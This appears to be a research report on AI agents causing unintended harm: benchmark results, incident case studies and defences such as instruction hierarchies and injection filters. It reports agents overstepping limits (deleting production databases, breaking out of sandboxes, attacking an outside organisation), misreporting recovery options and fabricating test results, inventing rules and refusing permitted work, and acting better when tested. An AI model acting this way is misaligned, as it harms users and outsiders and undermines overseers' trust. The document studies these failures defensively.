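An agent can also do less than its user intended by following rules the user never set. Edwin Arbus, a spokesman for Anthropic, said on 28 November 2026 that during long tasks Claude sometimes makes up rules and follows them so strictly that it refuses permitted actions. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), which reports his remarks, adds that users can ask Claude to reconsider and drop these rules.

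### Errors that later steps build on

The attack by Opus 4.6 on an outside organisation began when the model mistakenly gave its intended target a duplicate network address, which broke the target and made the exercise impossible. The model tried eight times to quit, but the set-up had no working way to do so, and it began looking for other ways to finish. It got onto the internet, mistook the organisation's machine for a target and found a password in a file there. It then used the password to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and changed the system's settings.

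Each step followed from the one before. The original mistake damaged only the exercise, and the agent would probably have harmed nobody if it had been able to stop there. So the people who designed the exercise also contributed to the outcome.

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, describe a simpler chain of events. They asked agents to set aside 20,000 gigabytes of disk space as extra memory, a request that was harmless in itself because the test machine had far too little space to fulfill it. After failing in the graphical disk program, the agents kept trying with powerful disk commands, which sometimes damaged the machine so badly that it could no longer start.

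### How a small error becomes a large loss

An agent can delete a thousand files with one command, so quickly that the user may see only the result. A person deleting them by hand would have many chances to notice an unfamiliar name.

The agent's permissions determine how far an error spreads. Jones, Zhang and colleagues asked an agent to create a restricted account for remote login. The agent misread the task and turned on password login for every account, which exposed the whole machine to attack. It could not have made that change without permission to edit system-wide settings.

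The size of the loss then depends on how much the user can get back. If an error destroys *n* items of equal value *v*, and the user can recover a share *r* of them, the loss is

*n* × *v* × (1 − *r*)

The harm from an agent's misjudgement depends partly on whether the user has a backup. If an agent deletes 1,000 files because it used the wrong file pattern, the user loses 10 of them when a backup restores 99%, and all 1,000 when there is no backup.

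In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. One file looks outdated but holds the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four coding agents they tested deleted it. Moving it to a recoverable bin would have been the same mistake, but the user could have undone it. Broad permissions can also make recovery impossible, because an agent that can reach the backups can delete them. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an agent erased a company's production database and the backup stored alongside it.

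### Tests of harmful actions on harmless instructions

Researchers have measured how often agents do harm when no attacker is involved, and the rates they report range from under 1% to more than 90%. Much of the difference comes from how they chose the tasks and what they counted as harm.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues define an unintended behaviour as an unsafe action that departs from what the user meant, when both the instructions and the environment are harmless. They exclude plain mistakes, such as aiming badly and clicking "Delete" when trying to save a file, because they expect more capable models to stop making them. They count the change to the remote-login settings because the agent misread what the task required and planned the change.

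Anthropic draws this line differently. Its "honest mistakes" include false beliefs about what an action will affect, some of which Jones, Zhang and colleagues would count as unintended behaviour. Their line is hard to apply because it depends on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Operator, one of the agents they tested, doesn't show its reasoning, so they had to judge it by its actions alone. The distinction also doesn't change the harm to the user, who loses a file even if the agent deleted it with a badly aimed click.

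The researchers started from 66 ordinary tasks in OSWorld, a public benchmark for desktop agents. For each task, they used a language model to identify a harm that could plausibly occur and to reword the request so that the harm was more likely. The new request still had to sound like something a real user might ask, and there had to be a safe way to carry it out. If the agent behaved safely, they had the model revise the request and tried again, up to ten times.

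The table gives the share of these starting points from which the search eventually produced harm, according to an automated judge.

| Agent | Tasks in the operating system's own programs | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 86.7% |

These figures come from a deliberate search for wordings that lead to harm, so they don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. For Haiku and Operator, the table includes only tasks that the agent had completed safely five times out of five with the original wording. Most of the requests that led to harm needed at least one revision. The results show that small changes in wording can turn a safe task into a harmful one. The figures are also somewhat too high, because human reviewers confirmed only 79.5% of the harms they checked.

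The same wording could cause harm with more than one model. The researchers took 117 requests confirmed to have caused harm with Haiku or Opus and gave each one to seven other agents, three times per agent. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the requests caused harm at least once. Vague requests to clean something up repeatedly caused harm because agents deleted too much.

Shayegani and colleagues tested agents for "blind goal-directedness", which they define as pursuing a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They wrote 90 tasks, 30 for each of three problems. In some, a harmless instruction involved harmful content, such as a request to share meeting notes that contained private remarks. Others left out something the agent needed to know. In one, the user asked the agent to run a script to tidy a folder that contained two scripts. Agents often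 chose a script by its name without reading it, and deleted every file. The remaining tasks were contradictory or impossible.

Across nine models, the agents set out to do the undesired thing in 80.8% of tasks and completed it in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 set out to do it least often, in 63.3% of tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, in 95.5%. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, set out to do it in 88.8% of tasks but completed it in only 17.7%. As with the early injection tests, a low completion rate can simply mean that the agent isn't very capable.

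The researchers refined the tasks through pilot runs until they reliably provoked this behaviour, so 80.8% is a poor estimate of how often it occurs in everyday work. They also found that telling agents to consider the context, or to pause and reflect before acting, lowered the rate but left a substantial risk. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have released several generations since.

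OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues, covers deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the model. Only the last of these concerns runaway automation, so an agent could improve its overall score without becoming safer on harmless requests. *OSGuard* (2026) argues that many existing tests make the harmful goal or the attack explicit. It instead uses ordinary tasks in which the danger comes from how the agent acts in the computer's current state.

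Qu and colleagues studied overeager actions by coding agents in 500 harmless scenarios. They used fixed rules to check each run for actions outside the user's request, such as deleting a particular file. The next table shows how often three models overstepped in four coding products. The last column gives the average share of tasks completed.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
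|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

How often an agent overstepped depended more on the product than on the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, so doing less work doesn't explain its lower rate. But the researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out, which may make its results look better than they were.

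The Claude Code figures don't apply to users who keep its approval checks on, because Qu and colleagues tested the agents with those checks disabled. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the rules had flagged were false alarms, all in one category of scenario. The true rates are therefore probably lower, but false alarms can't easily explain the wide gap between OpenHands and the other products.

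The effect of the consent passage is less certain. In 76 hand-picked scenarios, removing the passage raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for all three models. But when the researchers also varied the files, wording and other features at random, the effect for GLM-4.6 fell from 17.1 points to 2.6. A clear statement of limits seems to help, but how much depends on the task. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up with 10,000 runs, adapts its scenarios to the agent being tested, whereas Qu and colleagues gave every agent the same ones.

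### How newer models behave

Newer Claude models overstep much less often in Anthropic's own tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks could be solved only by leaving the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

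Two weeks later, Anthropic published an evaluation called Siren, which counts attempts to reach outside resources separately from actual misuse. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) gives misuse rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. The two sets of figures are not interchangeable, but both fell by more than 90% from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. Stating the sandbox's rules explicitly also reduced attempts to go beyond them.

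This is good evidence of progress on one kind of overreach, taking a forbidden resource to finish a task. It is weaker evidence of progress on vague requests or mistaken scope, since an agent can delete a colleague's files without leaving its sandbox. Jones, Zhang and colleagues repeated part of their search on Opus 4.5 and the newer Opus 4.6, using the starting points that had produced the most severe harm with Haiku. They provoked harm from Opus 4.5 in 93% of operating-system cases and 90% of multi-application cases, and from Opus 4.6 in 80% and 70%. That is a modest improvement, and Opus 4.6 is now several versions old.

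Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

Lim and Neo built their tests from real sessions to reduce this problem. A model acting as judge could hardly tell their continuations from genuine sessions, and none of the 900 runs contained an outright statement that it was a test. On their general 1-to-10 scale of overeagerness, the three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten runs received the lowest score. Serious overreach was therefore uncommon even in situations designed to invite it. DeepSeek V4 Flash both simulated the user and assigned these scores, which may have affected the results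 for the closely related DeepSeek V4 Pro.

An agent that stops too readily is also a problem, and a low rate of overstepping is less impressive if the agent leaves permitted work undone. According to figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card reported alongside Arbus's remarks, the model stopped without running an experiment in 63% of open-ended research sessions of medium difficulty. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. These figures don't show that training against overreach caused the early stops, and Anthropic found that changing the instructions and the surrounding software could reduce such stops.

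### Who decides what the user intended

Calling an action "unintended" assumes that someone knows what the user would have approved. Qu and colleagues make the assumption explicit. Let *A* be the set of actions that a request authorises, whether it states them or merely implies them. An action *a* is overeager if

*a* ∉ *A*, and *a* either changes something or reads sensitive data

The formula is precise, but the researchers had to decide what belonged in *A* for every scenario. Lim and Neo instead ask what a reasonable user would expect. Anthropic's automated reviewer applies the strictest standard and treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, although many users would expect the agent to delete at least a few.

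Asking the user afterwards doesn't always show whether the agent went beyond what they intended. Someone whose agent deleted old installers may be pleased with the extra space until they learn that one of the installers is no longer available anywhere. They may then sincerely say they never wanted the agent to delete anything. A fairer test is whether the user would have agreed if the agent had told them, just before acting, exactly what the action would affect.

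Under this test, a loosely related remark doesn't count as consent. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its reviewer had allowed and found that the reviewer had usually recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. In one case, a user asked an agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer let the agent overwrite the project's shared history, which the user hadn't mentioned. A user's approval of one action also didn't cover a similar action later in the session.

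The case for user error is that users choose the wording of the request, the product and the permissions. Someone who gives an agent access to a live database and a one-line request takes an avoidable risk. The experiments partly support this, since a single project rule stopped two of the three models Lim and Neo tested from tampering with a locked file. Users who turn off approval checks also remove a protection the developer provided.

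Overstepping can be blamed on design because developers know people write vague requests and can decide what an agent does with them. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the same model, given the same requests, overstepped 25 times as often in one product as in another, so careless wording can't explain the difference. Even a clear prohibition doesn't always work, since Kimi K3 still tried to get around the lock in 13 sessions.

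Even developers have trouble writing complete instructions. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on random web pages for Anthropic when it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions barred it from creating accounts and submitting destructive content, but not from submitting forms. That omission did not mean Anthropic had approved the tip. If a company that builds agents can't anticipate every action it needs to forbid, ordinary users can't reasonably be expected to either.

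The argument for blaming the agent's design is stronger when the request is vague. A careless request makes a wrong guess more likely, but it doesn't authorise whatever the agent guesses. The developer can make the agent ask before acting on a guess that could cause irreversible harm, and that one change protects every user. The user bears more of the responsibility if they approved a specific action after seeing an accurate description of its effects, or overrode a warning about that specific risk.

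Neither argument settles what an agent's operator or developer owes to outsiders. A colleague whose branch an agent deletes made no request, and the user had no right to approve the deletion on their behalf. The same is true of the organisation whose machine Opus 4.6 attacked. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that AI companies could face criminal investigations if victims of such attacks file complaints.

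## Documented cases of runaway automation

Most published cases of runaway automation involve deleted data, which people notice quickly. Independent investigators have examined few of them. The account usually comes from the person who lost the data, sometimes with a reply from a company whose product or service was involved. Many accounts also quote the agent's explanation of what it did, which is weak evidence of the cause because the model writes it after the event, often in reply to an angry user.

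In 2026, agents that AI companies were testing also accessed outside systems without authorisation. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that in July some of these agents compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The cases below come from ordinary use.

### Commands that missed their target

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, quoting Mashable, describes him as a product lead at the security company Cyware who was experimenting with AI-written code. Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that the user asked the agent to rename its working folder and move the files into a new subfolder.

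The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent went on as if it had worked and moved the files one at a time. If a destination folder doesn't exist, Windows can treat its name as a new name for the file, so each file overwrites the one before it. The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page records that the moves overwrote all but one file and that attempts to reverse them failed.

Vanlightly notes that the user's post is no longer available, but an editor's note on the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1178* page points to Gupta's report on GitHub and to what he presented as a full record of the session. A session record is better evidence than a summary because other people can compare each command with its result, though this one still comes from the user alone.

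In late 2025, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reported on Reddit that its agent had run a delete command on the top level of his D: drive instead of on a project's folder. He had asked the agent to clear the project's cache, which holds temporary files that a program can recreate. He had chosen a mode in which the agent runs commands without asking, and the command bypassed the recycle bin. He said recovery software failed to restore many of his files. Google said it was investigating, but the details come only from the user.

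Alexey Grigorev, founder of the education site DataTalks.Club, lost a live database in a similar way but recovered it. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that Grigorev was using Claude Code to build a new website on infrastructure shared with DataTalks.Club's course platform. The agent created duplicate resources by mistake. When it tried to delete them, it also deleted the platform's production database.

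Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, after Grigorev paid for faster support. He published the details in March 2026, writing that he had relied too heavily on the agent to run commands in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources. He took much of the blame, which makes his account somewhat more believable.

### The folder links that led to live files

In September 2026 a developer described on Reddit how Claude Code had deleted tens of thousands of working files while clearing out a test copy. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* and the Czech site Volný record most of the details.

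The developer gave the agent 11 repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-option data. The instructions were to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten jobs went smoothly, but the last one went wrong.

1. Request. The agent had to replace an old test copy of the software with a fresh one, apply the repairs and test them, all without touching the live files.
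2. Permissions. It could write a program and run it, and that program could delete files in the live folder as well as in the test copy.
3. Hidden links. The old copy held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction looks like a normal Windows folder but leads to another folder on the same computer. These junctions led back to the live files.
4. Error. The agent wrote a script in the programming language Python to remove the old copy. The script had a check to stop it from following symbolic links, which are another kind of pointer to files elsewhere. The check did not recognise junctions, so the script went through them and deleted whatever it found on the other side.
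5. Loss. In 103 seconds the script deleted 55,550 files. The developer had wanted 7,332 of them gone, and the other 48,218 were live.
6. Recovery. Git, the program that tracked the project's versions, kept its history on the same disk. The script deleted that too. Git's index survived and still listed 7,221 file paths, but it could not restore the contents.

About 87% of the deletions were therefore unintended. The script deleted an average of nearly 540 files a second, too fast for anyone to read the names and step in.

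This is an unusually clear case of mistaken scope. The agent had an instruction to leave the live files alone, and its script included a precaution against following links, but neither helped because the agent was wrong about where the folders led. A stricter instruction would probably have made no difference. The ten successful jobs were poor evidence about the eleventh because only the eleventh involved clearing out the old copy.

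The only source for this case is a Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar and Volný agree on the main figures, but both drew on that post, so their agreement shows only that they reported it accurately. The story is more credible because the intended and unintended deletions add up exactly to the total, and because Python's standard check for symbolic links does miss junctions. But someone inventing the story could have got both details right, and Anthropic is not known to have confirmed it.

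TechRadar reports that the post drew more than 1,400 responses, most of them blaming the developer for not keeping a copy of the project on another computer or service. The missing backup explains why the loss was so hard to reverse, but not why the agent deleted the files.

### Actions that the user had ruled out

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to make any changes. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent deleted a live production database on 18 July despite repeated instructions. It reportedly also fabricated data and test results.

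The agent could do this because it had access to the live database while working on a development version. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that LatestLY reproduces, calling it "unacceptable" and something that should never be possible. His confirmation is the best evidence in the case because it counts against his company. Replit then began separating development databases from live ones automatically.

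The agent told Lemkin that it could not roll the database back to an earlier state. That was wrong, and he recovered the data, but accounts differ on how. Fortune (2025) reports that he did it manually. Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that "the rollback did work". If so, the main danger was that he might have believed the agent and given up.

Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer about the rollback or not known what recovery options existed, and the evidence doesn't show which. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when asked, rated the damage 95 out of 100. A model trained on people's descriptions of their own mistakes can produce such phrases whatever caused the deletion.

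Summer Yue, an AI safety and alignment researcher at Meta, had trouble stopping the assistant agent OpenClaw in late February 2026. TechRadar reports that she first tried it on a small "toy" inbox, where it behaved as she intended. She then gave it access to her real Gmail account, where it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and kept going after she told it to stop.

Yue said that her real inbox held so much text that the software summarised the earlier conversation and lost her instruction to check with her before acting. That would also explain why the problem didn't appear in the trial run, since a small inbox would not have filled the context. She had the expertise to make a good guess, but nobody has published an independent check. She may have permanently lost fewer emails than the agent removed from her inbox, because archiving in Gmail doesn't delete a message and deleted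 mail normally stays in the bin for 30 days.

### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The company's founder and its cloud provider both published detailed accounts, so this case is easier to cross-check than most.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the founder, Crane, describes an agent doing a routine task in a staging environment, a version of the system set aside for testing. The agent was running in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When it met a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single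 request. The request deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds and without a confirmation step.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms most of this. The agent found a token on the user's machine, and Railway's system accepted it as it would a token from any automated program. Abdelwahab also admits a fault on Railway's side. Deleting a volume through the company's website could be undone for 48 hours, but the route the agent used deleted it immediately.

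Crane, who created the credential, writes that it was for adding and removing custom domains, the web addresses attached to his services. Press reports describe it differently. Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* at one point calls it a password. Rambler's *Cursor на базе Claude за 9 секунд удалил базу PocketOS* describes a token for working with user data, which may be a translation error, because the Russian word for "custom" can also mean "user". Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) describes a long-lived token with access to the whole account, which fits Crane's description of what the agent could do with it.

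Anysphere created Cursor, as Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports. Anthropic supplied the model, and Railway stored the data. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, incorrectly states that Anthropic operates Cursor.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have used a safer token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token had full permissions. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, including a token limited to one environment within one project, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

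Crane's claim was therefore too broad, and a token restricted to the staging environment should have protected the live database. His point about operations was better supported, because the account, workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act but not what it can do there. Only tokens meant for outside applications offer finer permissions.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it gave the reply that his title calls a "confession". It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken every principle it was given. The agent did go beyond its task, since nobody had asked for a deletion, but it is less clear that it broke the written rule. Chandler and others repeated that it had ignored a ban on destructive commands, but the rule it quoted forbids destructive *git* commands unless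 the user asks for them, and a request to Railway is not a git command. If the agent's explanation is right, it was both overeager and mistaken about what the deletion would affect.

Accounts of the loss changed over the weekend. Crane published his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. He had restored a backup from three months earlier, so reservations made since then were missing. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

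On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. Abdelwahab writes that the customer was running again "with all their data". ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* also reports the recovery.

Other records still describe a permanent loss. The OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss" in a summary marked as AI-generated. A month after the recovery, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) stated in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* that some recent data was permanently lost. They most likely relied on early coverage, which was accurate when it appeared. The confirmations from Crane and Railway are better evidence because the two had been in open dispute and had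 no obvious reason to agree on a false recovery.

Each side's account also assigns blame. Sarah Bedell of Railway told Chandler that a "rogue customer AI" had been given a token with full permissions, and that much of the delay occurred because a support engineer thought someone else was handling the request. Crane blamed Cursor and especially Railway, and had contacted lawyers. When the data was restored, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. The evidence for the deletion is strong, but the only source for the agent's reasons is the text Crane published.

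### Two losses with an unclear cause

The Swedish version of the television competition *The Challenge* lost its finished edit weeks before broadcast. Unnamed sources claimed to the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted the season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (15 October 2026). A backup system had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the producers had to edit the whole season again.

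TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the programme, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Both accounts could be partly right if a person gave an agent access it should not have had. But nobody has publicly identified the agent, what it was supposed to do or the command that deleted the files. The loss is well established, but the case is weak evidence of runaway automation because the agent's role in the loss has not been established.

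William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described a smaller loss in November 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Claude had found one wrong page reference but had not yet edited anything.

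The agent asked whether Baude could restore the files from Dropbox, an online storage service, or whether it should try again through the browser. The files were restored from Dropbox. Baude is a named and credible witness to the loss, but it isn't known which Claude model he used or which action deleted the files. The task did not call for any deletions, so a mistake about scope or a badly formed command seems more likely than an overeager clean-up, though this is a guess based on the request and the result. The agent called the deletion an accident, but that adds little evidence.

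The message did let Baude act quickly. In the Replit case, the agent misinformed its user about what he could recover. An agent's report after an error can therefore affect how much is lost, even when it is poor evidence of the cause.

### Cyera's 188 cases

Halamish and Tokarev, of the data security company Cyera, tried to count such incidents by collecting 7,246 publicly reported records from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, the OECD's tracker, safety research, the security press and online discussions. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to remove irrelevant records and sort the rest, then reviewed the results by hand.

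This left 344 cases that they considered verified and relevant to businesses. They write that in 188 of these cases, an autonomous system directly harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. The largest subgroup with a published count is 65 cases of deleted data or code, mostly involving coding agents.

The three main categories contain 59 cases of weak access control or bypassed restrictions, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage, for a total of 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. They also describe the 188 cases in two ways, first as causing direct harm without an attacker and later as involving companies' production environments.

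Duplicate reports could also have inflated the count. Halamish and Tokarev list three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a $47,000 bill. The matching amounts may be a coincidence, or all three may be versions of the same story.

Their definition also covers more than runaway automation. One example is a customer-service system for the American retailer Sears that exposed 3.7 million records. They attribute the exposure to a publicly accessible database, a failure to secure stored data that doesn't require an agent to do anything unexpected. Another example is robotaxis that stopped and stranded passengers.

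Many other cases come from users' complaints on GitHub. In one, Claude Code moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between two of the user's own accounts when the user had asked it only to close a trade. In another, it created a new cloud project with billing attached, though the trigger remained unclear. These reports may well be true, but they describe what users believe happened, and the company may never confirm them.

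Cyera also has a commercial interest in the problem. Its *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series promoting Agent Guardian, a product it launched at the Black Hat security conference. This doesn't make the collection wrong, but it is a reason to want the full list of cases, with the source of each case and how it was sorted.

Even a perfect list would not give a rate. Let *N* be the number of tasks that people gave to agents, *p* the share that caused serious harm and *q* the share of those harmful tasks that became public and reached the collection. The expected number of cases is

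*C* = *N* × *p* × *q*

Cyera has an estimate of *C* but not of the other three. Dividing 188 by 7,246 gives 2.6%, but all of those records already concerned AI incidents, so the figure doesn't measure the chance that a user's next task will go wrong.

The same problem affects the trend. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they note came as businesses widely adopted coding agents. If people gave agents ten times as many tasks, the case count *C* would rise tenfold even if each task were as safe as before. It would also rise if a few well-known deletions led more people to report their own. The rise therefore doesn't show whether agents have become more dangerous, less dangerous or neither.

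Underreporting has the opposite effect. Halamish and Tokarev expect that many companies don't disclose exposed secrets and excessive permissions, or never notice them. A deleted database is harder to miss, so deletions probably make up a larger share of public reports than of actual errors.

Some reports of deletions are probably false alarms. In May 2026 a Railway customer reported that the company's own agent had erased a database volume and created an empty one (danniel-porto, 2026, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). Railway's support bot replied that the customer's screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded", which meant the system had never applied them. The bot could have been wrong, but a collection of incidents that relied on the original complaint alone would have counted a destroyed database.

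Surveys don't depend on public reports but can be just as hard to interpret. The security company Trellix surveyed 600 heads of information security, and 95% linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past year. An insider incident is one that involves someone or something with legitimate access. Help Net Security points out that the figure counts any linked incident and doesn't show how many were serious.

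### The main cases compared

In the table, "strong" means the company running the affected product or service confirmed the main facts. "Moderate" means a named user gave a specific account, and "weak" means the account is anonymous or disputed. The ratings apply to the event as a whole, and the evidence for how it happened is often weaker, particularly where it depends on an agent's own explanation.

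| Likely mechanism | Case | Loss and recovery | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed step treated as a success | Gemini CLI, July 2025 | All but one file overwritten; attempts to undo failed | Moderate: named user and his session record |
| Mistaken scope | Google Antigravity, late 2025 | Contents of a drive; many files not recovered | Weak: one user's Reddit account; Google said it was investigating |
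| Mistaken scope | Claude Code and DataTalks.Club, reported March 2026 | Production database; restored within 24 hours | Moderate: named user's detailed account |
| Mistaken scope | Claude Code and folder links, September 2026 | 48,218 live files; no known recovery | Weak: Reddit post since deleted |
| Action against an explicit instruction | Replit, July 2025 | Production database; recovered | Strong: user and Replit's chief executive |
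| Instruction lost from the context | OpenClaw and Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026 | Hundreds of emails deleted or archived; extent of lasting loss unclear | Moderate: named user with relevant expertise |
| Overeager workaround, found credential and mistaken scope | Cursor and PocketOS, April 2026 | Production database; recovered within days | Strong: founder and Railway |
| Unknown | Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, reported October 2026 | Finished edit; raw footage survived | Weak: unnamed sources blame an agent, broadcaster denies it |
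| Unknown, possibly mistaken scope | Claude and William Baude's notes, November 2026 | Syllabus and a year of notes; recovered from Dropbox | Moderate: named user |

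## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

An agent can do harm only when the model makes a wrong choice and has enough access to carry it out. PocketOS lost its database because an agent guessed wrongly about a deletion and had found a token that permitted it. Training and filters make wrong choices less likely, and restrictions on access limit the damage when the model still makes one.

### Training models to rank instructions

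Developers train models to prioritize instructions from some sources over others. Wallace and colleagues proposed this in 2024, with three levels of priority. OpenAI now uses four levels, with its own system messages first, then the developer's messages, the user's messages and the output of tools. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, which gives ten pairs of sources that a model must rank correctly.

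Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a calculation. Let *B*ᵢ₋₁ be the set of replies that respect every source considered so far, and let *C*ᵢ be the set that respects the next source down. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they don't

The model therefore ignores a lower-priority source only when it conflicts with a higher-priority one. Taken literally, this rule leaves a gap, because a planted instruction can add a task without contradicting anything. For example, an instruction planted in a web page to send an email doesn't conflict with a user's request to summarize the page.

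Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on exercises that each contained a high-priority rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a blank for a lower-priority message. A second model filled the blank with an attack, tried it on GPT-5-Mini and revised it. A short program checked whether the reply obeyed the rule, and GPT-5-Mini received a reward if it did.

After training, the model resisted 100% of the prompt injections in OpenAI's fixed set, up from 44%. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the model on the exercises and let them refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Most of the exercises were simple conflicts between rules, so the 11.7% figure doesn't measure how often agents would be hijacked. Training can reduce successful attacks by two thirds, but some attacks still succeed when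 people keep refining them.

The training made the model slightly less useful, and its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. The training also included exercises that penalised needless refusals, to keep the model from refusing too much. Without them, its score on harmless requests was 0.83 instead of 0.95. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that models can still give too much internal weight to a lower-priority request, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a text's style can influence a model more than its role tag.

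Ranking instructions helps against runaway automation only if someone has written a relevant rule. The project rule in Lim and Neo's locked-file test stopped two of three models, but a request to "tidy" a folder contains no second instruction for the model to rank. A user's warning and a user's goal also have equal rank. Guo and colleagues gave a monitoring model guidelines under which the later of two equal instructions takes priority. An agent that applied this rule could read "finish the clean-up" as cancelling an earlier "don't delete anything until I've checked".

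### Filtering incoming text

A filter examines text before it reaches the agent's context. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds. One uses a separate model that compares incoming text with the user's request and removes any instructions that don't belong. Others rewrite suspicious passages, mark outside text as untrusted or repeat the user's task after it.

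When the filter in Claude Code detects a likely injection, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning to distrust the content and return to the user's request, according to Anthropic. A false alarm therefore doesn't remove useful material, but the warning works only if the model under attack heeds it.

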